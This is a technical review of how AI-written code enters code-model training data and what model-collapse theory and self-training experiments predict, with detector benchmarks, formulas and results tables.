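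### How well detectors work

A lab could try to remove AI-written code with a detector. Some detectors are models fine-tuned on labelled examples, like the classifier Daniotti and colleagues used to estimate AI's share of Python functions. Simpler ones count words or structural features such as loops and nesting. Others need no labelled examples and use a language model to check whether the code's tokens are ones a model would be likely to choose.

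*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these methods on code from 77 models in nine programming languages. The researchers trained detectors on contest-style programs in Python, Java and C++ and scored them by macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and counts human and AI code equally. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.46 on this test. The detectors averaged 0.63 on familiar languages and kinds of program, 0.42 on contest programs in new languages, and only 0.20 on research code and general-purpose software in familiar languages. A score so far below guessing means the detectors had learned signs of authorship that point the wrong way in other kinds of code.

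In 2025, *MultiAIGCD* found that detectors did worse on languages missing from their training data, especially Go, and *AI Code in the Wild* found that seven detectors built for ordinary text worked poorly on code. Detectors also do worse on new models. When Orel and colleagues had detectors name the family of models behind a piece of code, they scored 0.15 on average for models in their training data and 0.05 for unseen models from the same families. The best detector attributed 48 percent of the StarCoder family's code to humans, perhaps because those models learned mostly from human code and imitate it closely.

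Edited code is also difficult. In a separate test with four categories, the best detector labelled the samples as follows:

| True origin | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Labelled mixed | Labelled disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| AI | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Mixed: human code that a model rewrote or completed | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |
| Disguised: AI code made to look human | 7.3% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% |

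The detector classified most of the mixed code as purely AI-written. Its training data included disguised code, which helps explain its good result on that kind of code. *Droid* (2025) found most existing detectors almost useless on disguised code.

Keeping only the code labelled human would remove 97 percent of the AI-written code in this test, but also 23 percent of the human code. Unusual human code would be the most likely to be lost. Orel and colleagues found some human programs that every detector labelled as AI-written, and these programs fell outside the human patterns in the training data. No AI-written sample fooled every detector. A lab that filtered this way to prevent model collapse would discard some of the rare human code it most needs.

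### Markers, old archives and provenance records

Developers' own labels are more reliable than detectors but cover far less code. Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments that mention 11 AI tools, then removed those in which the tool had not written code. In their manual checks, 85% to 88% of the remaining files involved AI. The search covered code up to the end of 2025 but produced only 19,816 files. Labels in commit messages are far more common, but a dataset of code snapshots like The Stack v3 leaves those messages out. It does record which commit each snapshot came from, so a lab could look up the messages on GitHub.

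Code from before 2022 avoids the problem, since capable assistants were not yet in wide use. A model trained only on that code would know none of the frameworks and language features released since. A lab could instead give old code more weight and include newer code selectively. The unfiltered edition of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* has a modification time for every file, but these times are only as accurate as GitHub's data.

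Software Heritage offers a better way to establish a file's age. By late 2025 it had collected 26 billion distinct source files and 50 billion revisions, with dates, authors and messages. Lozhkov and colleagues published the archive's identifiers for the files in The Stack v2, so anyone can trace them. A commit's date comes from the developer's computer and may be wrong, but a file that the archive already held in 2020 is certainly older than today's assistants. Di Cosmo (2026), who directs Software Heritage, presents this traceability as part of the answer to what he calls the "(Gen)AI tidal wave". For new files, the records show who committed the code but not whether a person or a model wrote it.

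### Where fresh data could come from

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, long supplied human explanations of code. Huang and colleagues used its question pages to help train the classifier that picked out programming content from the web. New questions have fallen steeply since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, as developers take their problems to chatbots. The old answers remain, but new tools get far fewer public explanations from people than older tools did.

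Much of that conversation now takes place in chats and agent sessions, which belong to the companies that run them. GitHub trains on sessions from its individual Copilot plans unless users opt out, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats and coding sessions with users' permission. A session can show what the developer wanted, which attempts failed and what the developer corrected, and little of this appears in a finished repository. But a model writes most of the text in a session, so the fresh data is mainly the developer's requests, edits and rejections.

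### What the leading labs don't publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the mix of code they train on. ByteDance complains in *Seed-Coder* that the makers of the best closed models have disclosed very little about their data. These companies may buy human-written code, train private detectors of AI-written code or give recent public code less weight, but outsiders can't check.

The open recipes share most of their steps, and those steps let in a good deal of AI-written code, especially from popular projects. Any lab that includes recent GitHub code in pre-training has therefore almost certainly included code written by models. That code could make up a few percent of the training mix or much more, depending on how heavily the lab weights recent code.

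## What model-collapse theory predicts

AI-written code may already make up several percent of some training mixes. Model-collapse theory predicts what happens when successive generations of models train on such a mix. It starts from the fact that a finite sample leaves some things out, and a model trained only on another model's sample can't recover them.

### Two small cases

Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. A model of it needs only two numbers, the mean and the variance, which measures spread. Draw M values from the model, fit a new model to them, draw M values from the new model, and repeat. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is:

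new variance = (1/M) × the sum of (value − sample mean)²

The sample mean lies closer to the M values than the true mean does, because it comes from those same values. The estimate is therefore slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/M) × old variance

With M = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent per generation and halves after 69 generations. With M = 10,000, it takes about 6,900 generations to halve. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, so the variance stays constant on average. It still eventually shrinks to zero in almost every run, but a few runs with very large variance keep the average up.

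The second case is closer to code. Suppose a coding pattern, such as a workaround for an obscure compiler bug, appears in 1 of every 10,000 files. A model learns this frequency exactly and then writes 10,000 new files. Each file lacks the pattern with probability 0.9999, so the chance that all of them lack it is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the pattern is missing from the training data of the next model and its successors.

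If the pattern survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation. The probability that it has disappeared rises to 53 percent by the second generation and 84 percent by the tenth. Its average share over many runs stays at 1 in 10,000, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives. Out of 1,000 such patterns, about 160 would be left after ten generations, and these would be on average about six times as common as at the start. A pattern that starts in ten files has only an 18 percent chance of disappearing within ten generations.

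Real corpora contain many millions of files, so chance alone would threaten only much rarer patterns. Sampling temperature can do more damage. A model running at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If it has learned that developers solve a problem one way 90 percent of the time and another way 10 percent, then at T = 0.7 it uses the rarer way only 4 percent of the time, however large the sample.

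### The experiments that started the worry

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse as a process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less. The paper identifies finite samples as the main source of error. Models that are too simple to represent the data, and training methods that favor certain solutions, can add to it.

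Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on a set of Wikipedia articles. This cut its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. The model then read each 64-token block of the training set and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. Perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they added a random 10 percent of the original data at each generation. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

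The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Like a low temperature, this favors common phrases, so the experiment probably overstates the degradation for models whose users sample with some randomness. The researchers also tested whether repeated phrases in the output caused the degradation, but penalizing repetition made the later models worse, about doubling their perplexity.

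In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained image generators from scratch in three kinds of loop. In the first, every model after the initial one learned only from earlier models' images. In the second, they also kept the original photographs in every training set, and in the third, they added new real images at each generation. They measured how realistic the generated images were and how much of the variety in real images they covered.

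When the training data contained no real images, both measures fell, and the damage was obvious after five generations. A faint cross-hatched flaw in the first model's pictures of faces grew stronger with each generation. Keeping the original photographs in the training data only slowed the decline. With enough new real images, the decline stopped, and the models settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was.

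Alemohammad and colleagues also generated images closer to each model's most typical output, as many image tools do to make pictures look better. The images stayed realistic but lost variety faster. Assistants that always offer the most conventional correct program could have the same effect on code. In simulations with Gaussian models, adding a modest amount of synthetic data to fresh data helped, because the synthetic data carried information from real data that earlier generations of models had seen. Beyond a certain amount it did harm, and that amount was lower when sampling favored typical outputs more strongly.

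### Keeping the old data

In the harshest of these tests, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Public code accumulates, though, since most old projects stay online. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing data with accumulating it. The researchers pre-trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of the same size, and the next model was trained either on that set alone or on all the sets so far, including the original.

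When synthetic data replaced the earlier training data, the models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation, and it rose faster when the models generated text at a low temperature. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, error stayed level or fell. Making the purely synthetic training set as large as the accumulated one slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, so volume alone does not explain the result. One weakness of the test is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data was already model output and much less varied than human writing.

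Image generators trained on celebrity faces did less well, as their error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces kept the main differences between people but seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. This is close to what Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse, even though accumulation limited the overall error.

To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation adds T examples, with random noise of variance σ². The expected error of the first model is:

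E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

An earlier analysis by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had shown that under replacement the error at generation n is n × E, because each generation adds fresh noise to the error it inherits. Under accumulation, the newest data makes up only 1/n of the training set, so its noise moves the model only 1/n as far. Error is a squared distance, so generation n adds E/n². The total is:

error at generation n = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

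However many generations follow, the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A middle case, in which the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, gives E × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This has no upper limit but grows very slowly. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Generation | Replacement | Growing set, latest model's output only | Accumulation |
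|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulation still does harm, even though the error has a limit. By generation 100, the accumulating model has trained on 100 times as much data as the first model, yet its error is more than 60 percent higher. If all of that data had come from humans, its error would have been at most about a hundredth of the first model's.

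### What counts as collapse

Whether this last case is model collapse depends on the definition. For *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject and identified eight definitions. Many of the papers never specified which one they used. The right-hand column below restates each definition for code.

| Definition of collapse | What it could look like in a code model |
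|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | The next model is suddenly much worse at predicting human-written code |
| Error rises at all | The next model is slightly worse than one trained only on human code |
| Error grows without limit over generations | Every new model is worse than the last, with no floor |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | Every request for a sorting function returns the same program |
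| The scaling law changes | Doubling the corpus improves the model less than it used to |
| Whole groups in the data vanish or blur together | The model mixes up the conventions of two web frameworks |
| Rare cases vanish | The model no longer knows the workaround for the compiler bug |
| Invented data appears | The model calls functions that no library contains |

These differences led researchers to interpret the same result in opposite ways. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept the original photographs in the training data, the error of their face generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

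A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when researchers repeatedly refit a Gaussian using the unbiased variance formula, its variance goes to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts a little further at each generation, not because the tails vanish. With the maximum-likelihood formula, which divides by the sample size M instead of M − 1, the expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance, so the "without limit" definition doesn't apply.

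Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the literature with what leading labs do. The labs keep their old data, have improved their filters, and train on more data than before, with Meta going from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Under these conditions, the researchers expect no catastrophic or endless rise in overall error. They do expect models to lose rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast. That loss could still harm a code model, which can lose thousands of rare techniques with little effect on its average error. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the position paper is not an independent check on them.

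### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, focused on the scaling law, the rate at which a model improves as its training data grows. They also used linear regression, with n examples and a synthetic share s. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far that rule is from the true one. When n is much larger than d, the error on real data is roughly:

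error ≈ σ²d/n + s²c²

The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor that more data can't lower if the synthetic share stays the same. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless their weight falls almost to zero.

They concluded that even 1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale, and *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1 percent. If σ² and c² are both 1 in the formula, a synthetic share of 1 percent gives a floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. With a share of 10 percent, the ordinary error reaches the floor at 100 examples per input, and with 30 percent at about 11. A small synthetic share therefore matters most for models trained on the most data.

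The accumulation result is consistent with this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error stays bounded from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it can also stop falling as the corpus grows. A lab could then pay for a corpus ten times larger and get a model no better than the last one.

Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments support the formula only in part. Small neural networks trained on handwritten digits stopped improving, as the theory predicts. They also trained GPT-2 models on simple stories mixed with stories that an earlier GPT-2 had written. When a moderate share of the stories was synthetic, extra data improved the models more slowly. The researchers expect a plateau to follow, based on the theory. When all the stories were synthetic, larger models did better than smaller ones with up to about 10 billion tokens of training data and worse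 with more than about 30 billion.

The floor holds only if c² stays fixed, but better generators lower c², and so does testing code before training on it. The formula also assumes that all synthetic data contains the same error. If ten model families with unrelated errors wrote equal amounts of code, the errors would partly cancel, and the calculated floor would be a tenth as high. Public agent code is far more concentrated. In Amplifying's weekly counts, Claude Code opened about three quarters of the pull requests. With shares like that, even unrelated errors would lower the floor by only about 40 percent, and errors that all models share would not cancel.

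An earlier paper by the same group, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarize, modeled synthetic data as real data with its tail cut off. In that model, enough real data overcomes the loss, but no amount of purely synthetic data restores the original rate of improvement. *SynthSentry* (2026) concludes that checks for synthetic data in a corpus should examine the tail instead of the average.

### How fast, and how much fresh data

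After enough generations, the model in the second small case has only one pattern left. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that, without fresh data, the expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With the roughly quadrillion tokens of public text in existence, labs could train trillions of models before noticing this collapse. Rare patterns disappear much sooner, as the compiler workaround shows, so the long timescale is reassuring only about the loss of all but one pattern.

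The pace of collapse also depends on whether the sample size grows. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyzes recursive training in which the sample size can change at each generation. In the Gaussian case, if the first sample has 100 values and each later sample is twice as large as the one before, the expected variance never falls below about 98 percent of the original. If the sample size instead grows by 100 values each time, the variance still goes to zero, but extremely slowly. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists sample growth, the quality of the first model and the share of real data kept among the conditions that earlier work has found to matter.

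Researchers disagree about how large the share of real data has to be to prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor damage with 10 percent real data. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that any share that stays above zero can be enough, but their proof assumes that the first model is good and that each later model starts from the previous one's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues note that no leading lab is known to train this way. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of real data don't stop collapse and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also calls for a high share of real data and describes collapse as inevitable without any real data.

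Much of this disagreement is again about definitions. A modest rise in perplexity over nine generations of a small model can look like success, but the standard is stricter in a proof about infinitely many generations. The accumulation results go the other way and allow the human share of the data to shrink towards zero without the error growing forever. In some cases, though, they require AI output to grow no faster than linearly, and GitHub's recent growth looks faster than that.

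### Models that learn from one another

These results all concern a single line of models, but public code comes from many companies' models, and each company can train on the others' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network. Each model is a point, with an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first. Human data is a point with no incoming arrows, because it doesn't change in response to any model. A frozen model is also a stable source, since its errors don't grow.

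A theorem for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models gives the exact conditions for collapse. Call a model cut off if it does not learn, directly or through other models, from any stable source. A model collapses exactly when it is cut off or learns, directly or through others, from a model that is. In one example, a model learns from a stable source and also from a model that trains only on its own output. Both models collapse, so learning from a stable source is not enough to prevent collapse.

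Wu and colleagues define collapse as an error much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By this standard, the accumulating regression model in the earlier table has collapsed by generation 100, when its error is more than 160 times that of its human-trained counterpart. For code, the condition on the network is easier to meet because the open recipes all include plenty of human code, so no model built from them is cut off from it. The danger would come if a system were trained only on its own code and its output then flooded GitHub.

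*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) treats the single-model loop as a special case in which each model puts all its training weight on its own output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) found in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that spreading the weight over other models can help as well as harm. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics, and both on a shared set of books. Over fifteen generations, the training data of both copies included text that the two had written.

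When half the data was model-written, both models kept nearly all of their skill in their own subject. The science model also got better at mathematics, its loss falling from 2.0 to 1.4. With only model-written data, the mathematics model got much worse at mathematics, its loss rising from 1.2 to 1.9. An even mix was also the best choice in the paper's theory.

But the models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar the two models' answers to the science questions were, on a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning. The similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the even mix and fell slightly to 0.70 when the models never saw each other's text. Similarly, a code model could learn a rare programming language from a competitor's public code while its style moved closer to the competitor's. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025)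 argues that differences between models protect against collapse, which suggests that gaining skill this way may weaken that protection.

### A rare pattern over the generations

A simple recursion shows how fresh data and a model's biases interact. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real code. Let x(t) be a pattern's share of the training data at generation t, and p its share in human code. Let h be the fresh share, the part of the training data that doesn't come from models, and a the amplification factor. Then:

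x(t+1) = h·p + (1 − h)·a·x(t)

Human code contributes the pattern at its natural rate p. The model-written part contains it at the rate a·x(t), since the model reproduces what it learned a times as often as it saw it. If (1 − h)·a is below 1, the share settles where the two sides balance:

x = h·p / (1 − (1 − h)·a)

The table gives this level as a multiple of p:

| Amplification factor | h = 0.6 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.1 |
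|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.88 | Keeps growing |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

With a = 0.8, a pattern eventually loses 12 percent of its natural share when 60 percent of the data is fresh, and 64 percent when 10 percent is fresh. The pattern never disappears, because fresh human code reintroduces it at every generation. Most of the change comes early. With h = 0.1, the share falls to 0.82p after one generation and 0.48p after five, and eventually approaches 0.36p.

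The share of an amplified pattern can settle or keep growing, depending on h. With a = 1.2 and h = 0.6, it settles at 1.15p. With h = 0.1, (1 − h)·a is 1.08, so the share grows every generation without settling. Growth is slow at first. Starting from p, the share reaches 3.6p after ten generations and about 100p after fifty, so a pattern in 1 of 10,000 files would by then be in 1 of 100. The amplification factor has to fall eventually as the pattern becomes common, since no pattern can appear in more than 100% of files.

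The tipping point is a fresh share of 1 − 1/a, which is about 17 percent for a = 1.2, 33 percent for a = 1.5 and 50 percent for a = 2. A corpus can therefore contain enough human code to keep slightly amplified patterns in check but not strongly amplified ones. So the amplification factor of individual bugs and habits matters at least as much as the overall share of AI-written code.

Low temperature can push a rare pattern's factor below 1. In the earlier example, the rarer of two methods fell from 10 percent to 4 percent, a factor of about 0.4. The common method rose from 90 to 96 percent, a factor of only 1.07, because it had little room to grow. Gates also change the factor. If code containing a certain bug passes the tests 70 percent as often as code in general, the tests turn a factor of 1.2 into 0.84. A reviewer who rejects anything unfamiliar similarly lowers the factor for good but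 unusual solutions.

### How well the assumptions fit public code

The theories that predict the worst outcomes assume that each model learns only from the one before it, but labs keep training on old human code too. Accumulation, where new data is added to the old, describes this better. But labs also filter and sample their data, and rarely train on all of it. Vu and colleagues consider a mix of accumulation and subsampling the most realistic regime. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the error seems to stabilize in this regime, but at the time of their paper nobody had proved that it must.

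The recursion counts all human code in the training mix as fresh, whether old or new. By the rough estimate for The Stack v3, models wrote about 8 percent of its raw code, so h is around 0.9. A pattern with a factor of 0.8 would then settle at 98 percent of its natural share, and one with a factor of 1.2 at 102 percent, so the loop has little effect at that level. Models write a third or more of new public code, so h will fall, but only as fast as new code becomes a larger share of the mix.

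Most of the theories treat synthetic data as a random sample of a model's output, and this is the assumption that fails most clearly. Developers choose what to ask for, and tests and reviewers reject some of the results. This selection can help by removing wrong code, and the results in the next two sections, from experiments on code models and studies of checked synthetic data, depend largely on it. Selection can also do harm. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work from 2026 showing that biased selection speeds up collapse, which agrees with what Alemohammad and colleagues saw when they favored typical images.

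Another weak assumption is that human data stays independent of the models. A programmer who has spent two years reading an assistant's suggestions may write like the assistant even when working alone. In the recursion, p would then drift towards x, and fresh code would pull the training data back less strongly each year. Nobody knows how large this effect is.

Several definitions of collapse also measure distance from a fixed body of human data, but code can move away from that data without getting worse. If models stopped writing a common but insecure kind of database query, their output would differ more from the human code of 2021, and their error in predicting that code would rise. Test results and security scans measure quality better here than perplexity on old files does, though they would not show that a rare technique had disappeared.

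The share of fresh human code also varies widely within one corpus. An old language like C has decades of human code, while a library released in 2026 may have little code that a person wrote alone. If only 30 percent of the code using the new library is human-written, a habit that models favor by a factor of 1.2 would settle at almost twice its natural share there, compared with 1.02 times its natural share in the corpus as a whole.

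## Experiments that retrain code models on their own output

Few studies have retrained code models on their own output. In two of them, small models drifted from their starting point, and in the one that ran tests, they solved far fewer problems. In a third, a much larger model improved after retraining mostly on programs that it had written and a formal verifier had checked. The three setups differ in almost every respect, so how much each result applies to real training depends on the details.

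### Five rounds of self-training

Song and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using four open models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on that selection for 3,000 steps. The retrained model then wrote the programs for the next round. The main runs lasted five rounds and used strict replacement, meaning they added no fresh human code.

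The researchers compared a run with no gate to four gated runs, two with external gates and two with self-gates, which relied on the model's own judgment. One external gate accepted any program that Python could compile, which checks the code's grammar without running it. The other applied fixed quality rules that rejected very short or very repetitive programs. For each self-gate, the model wrote 20,000 programs and the gate kept a quarter of them. One self-gate kept the programs with the lowest perplexity. The other compared the probabilities the model gave to the words "good" and "bad" as a verdict on each program. The paper calls its external gates "human-style", but it states that no person reviewed the code.

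The table shows pass@1 in percent after five rounds. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and MBPP+ does the same for a set of beginner-level Python exercises.

| Model | Benchmark | Start | No gate | Compiles | Quality rules | Self-gate: perplexity | Self-gate: good/bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
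| SantaCoder | MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| StarCoder2 | HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2 | MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Code Llama | HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| Code Llama | MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

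Every model ended far below its starting score, whatever the gate. Scores fell most on harder problems. At the start, only Qwen2.5-Coder could solve many of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench. With no gate, its score there fell from 23.8 percent to 3.3 percent after one round and to zero after five.

Larger models may lose less performance when retrained on their own output. With no gate, the models kept more of their original MBPP+ scores as size increased, from 6 percent for SantaCoder to 14 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder, 35 percent for StarCoder2 and 55 percent for Code Llama. But the HumanEval+ results don't follow this order, and the models also differ in training history.

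### What a gate can change

Song and colleagues describe a gate as a function r that gives each program a probability of acceptance between 0 and 1. If the model writes program c with probability p(c), the accepted programs follow a new distribution q:

q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(c) · r(c) over all programs

Z is the share of the model's output that the gate accepts. The gate can make some of the model's programs more common in the training data and others rarer, but it can't add programs that the model never writes.

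Suppose for some prompt a model writes a correct program 40 percent of the time, a wrong program that compiles 40 percent of the time, and a program with a syntax error 20 percent of the time. The table shows the training data that three gates would produce.

| Kind of program | Model's output | Compile gate | Gate that also rejects three quarters of the wrong programs | Self-gate that accepts everything with probability 0.9 |
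|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong but compiles | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Syntax error | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The compile gate removes the syntax errors but leaves correct and wrong programs in the same one-to-one ratio. A second round with this gate would change nothing, because every program already compiles. With the stricter gate, a second round would raise the correct share to 94 percent if the next model learned the 80-to-20 mix exactly. In general, each round multiplies the ratio of two kinds of programs by the ratio of their acceptance rates.

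The last column illustrates the paper's main theorem. If a self-gate gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, that score cancels out of the formula and q equals p, so the model trains on its own output as if it had no gate. The paper calls this the rubber-stamp regime. It could arise if the model's standard for good code shifted along with its output, so that each generation gave high scores to the kind of code it tends to write.

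An AI reviewer doesn't have to end up there. Song and colleagues also prove a limit on how far AI review can stray from an external standard. Let ε be the largest gap between the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities for any program, and let the external reviewer accept at least a share z of the model's output. If ε is smaller than z, the two sets of training data differ by at most:

2ε / (z − ε)

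The difference here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which can't exceed 2. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, the limit is 0.22, so at most 11 percent of the training data would change. If the external reviewer would accept only a tenth of the output, the limit rises to 2, which guarantees nothing. Small reviewing errors therefore matter most when most of the code is bad.

None of this explains why the models got worse. The formula assumes that each new model learns its training data exactly, and under that assumption a model with no gate would reproduce itself forever. Song and colleagues offer a separate argument about variety to explain the decline. They represent each program as a point in a high-dimensional space and assume that every round of training multiplies the spread of the points in each direction by a fixed factor. If one direction keeps its full spread and another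 keeps 0.9 of its spread each round, the variance in the second falls to 35 percent of its original value after five rounds. The output then varies along fewer and fewer directions. But the fixed factors are an approximation, and a loss of variety wouldn't by itself make programs fail their tests.

### Did external gates beat self-gates?

According to the abstract, stable recursive training needs verification from outside the model. No gate produced stable training, so the experiments don't test that conclusion directly, and the comparison between gates doesn't favor external ones. The self-gate based on "good" and "bad" finished first on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. Averaged over the four, it scored 12.7 percent, while the compile gate scored 10.8 and the other regimes about 9. On MBPP+, training without a gate averaged 12.2 percent, ahead of every gate, and the good/bad self-gate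 averaged 8.6.

Most of these differences are probably noise. The paper describes 200 attempts per problem, but its HumanEval+ scores are all multiples of 1/164, as they would be with a single attempt at each of the 164 problems. If so, the self-gate's three wins over the next best regime were by four, three and four problems. Scores moved by more than that from one round to the next. SantaCoder with this self-gate solved 10 problems after round four and 17 after round five, while Qwen2.5-Coder with no gate went from 21 to 7. A bad final round therefore accounts for a good deal of Qwen2.5-Coder's fall from 37.2 to 4.3 percent, since it still scored 12.8 percent after round four.

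Song and colleagues found similar evidence in a side experiment, where they randomly reversed some of the compile gate's decisions to see how much errors would hurt. The model kept 23 percent of its starting HumanEval score with no reversals, 4 percent with one decision in twenty reversed, and 26 percent with one in five reversed. A gate that makes four times as many mistakes shouldn't do better, so chance must account for much of the gap. The researchers ran each setting only once and didn't rank the settings based on this test.

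The tables also don't show a self-gate coming to accept nearly every program. The good/bad gate keeps the top quarter by rank, so its pass rate is 25 percent in every round. It could still rank programs badly, but its HumanEval+ results give no sign that its ranking had become useless. The perplexity gate's pass rate rose from 17 to 24 percent for SantaCoder, which the paper describes as a loss of filtering power, and stayed between 23 and 24 percent for StarCoder2. Even at the end, this gate was rejecting about three quarters of the programs.

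After five rounds, the researchers rated 89.8 percent of the programs accepted from Qwen2.5-Coder with the compile gate as able to run, compared with 33.4 percent with no gate and 32.0 percent with the self-gate. That rating is generous, because only 12 percent of the compile-gated programs from round one ran without an error. Another 76 percent stopped because a library was missing on the test machine, and the researchers counted those as passes. A Python program usually loads its libraries in its first few lines, so these passes are little evidence that the rest of the code works. By round five, the gate rejected only about one program in ten. It kept the code well formed but could not tell correct programs from wrong ones.

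Song and colleagues also tried making fresh, verified code 5 percent of the training data. The model kept 18 percent of its starting score, less than with filtering alone (25 percent) or with no gate (36 percent). That order is hard to explain except by chance, but it is unsurprising that so little fresh code didn't prevent the decline, because in the recursion from the theory section, a fresh share of 5 percent holds back only patterns that a model amplifies by a factor of less than about 1.05 per round.

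### How much of the damage came from the loop

Much of the damage in these experiments came in the first round, whereas model-collapse theory predicts errors that build up over generations. Averaged over the four models, 54 percent of the total HumanEval+ loss occurred in round one in the ungated runs, and 85 percent in the compile-gated runs. The original models wrote the training programs for that round, before any retraining, so inherited errors can't explain the drop. After round one, every gated regime scored between 13 and 15 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the ungated one.

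The fine-tuning itself is a likely cause of the first drop. Training a model for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs can make it memorise them and forget other things. The average training loss was mostly between 0.01 and 0.06, and a loss of 0.05 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 95 percent. Code is rarely that predictable unless the model has seen it before. The paper has no control run that trains the same models for the same number of steps on 5,000 human-written programs. If performance fell as much in that run, training on the models' own output would have little to do with the first drop.

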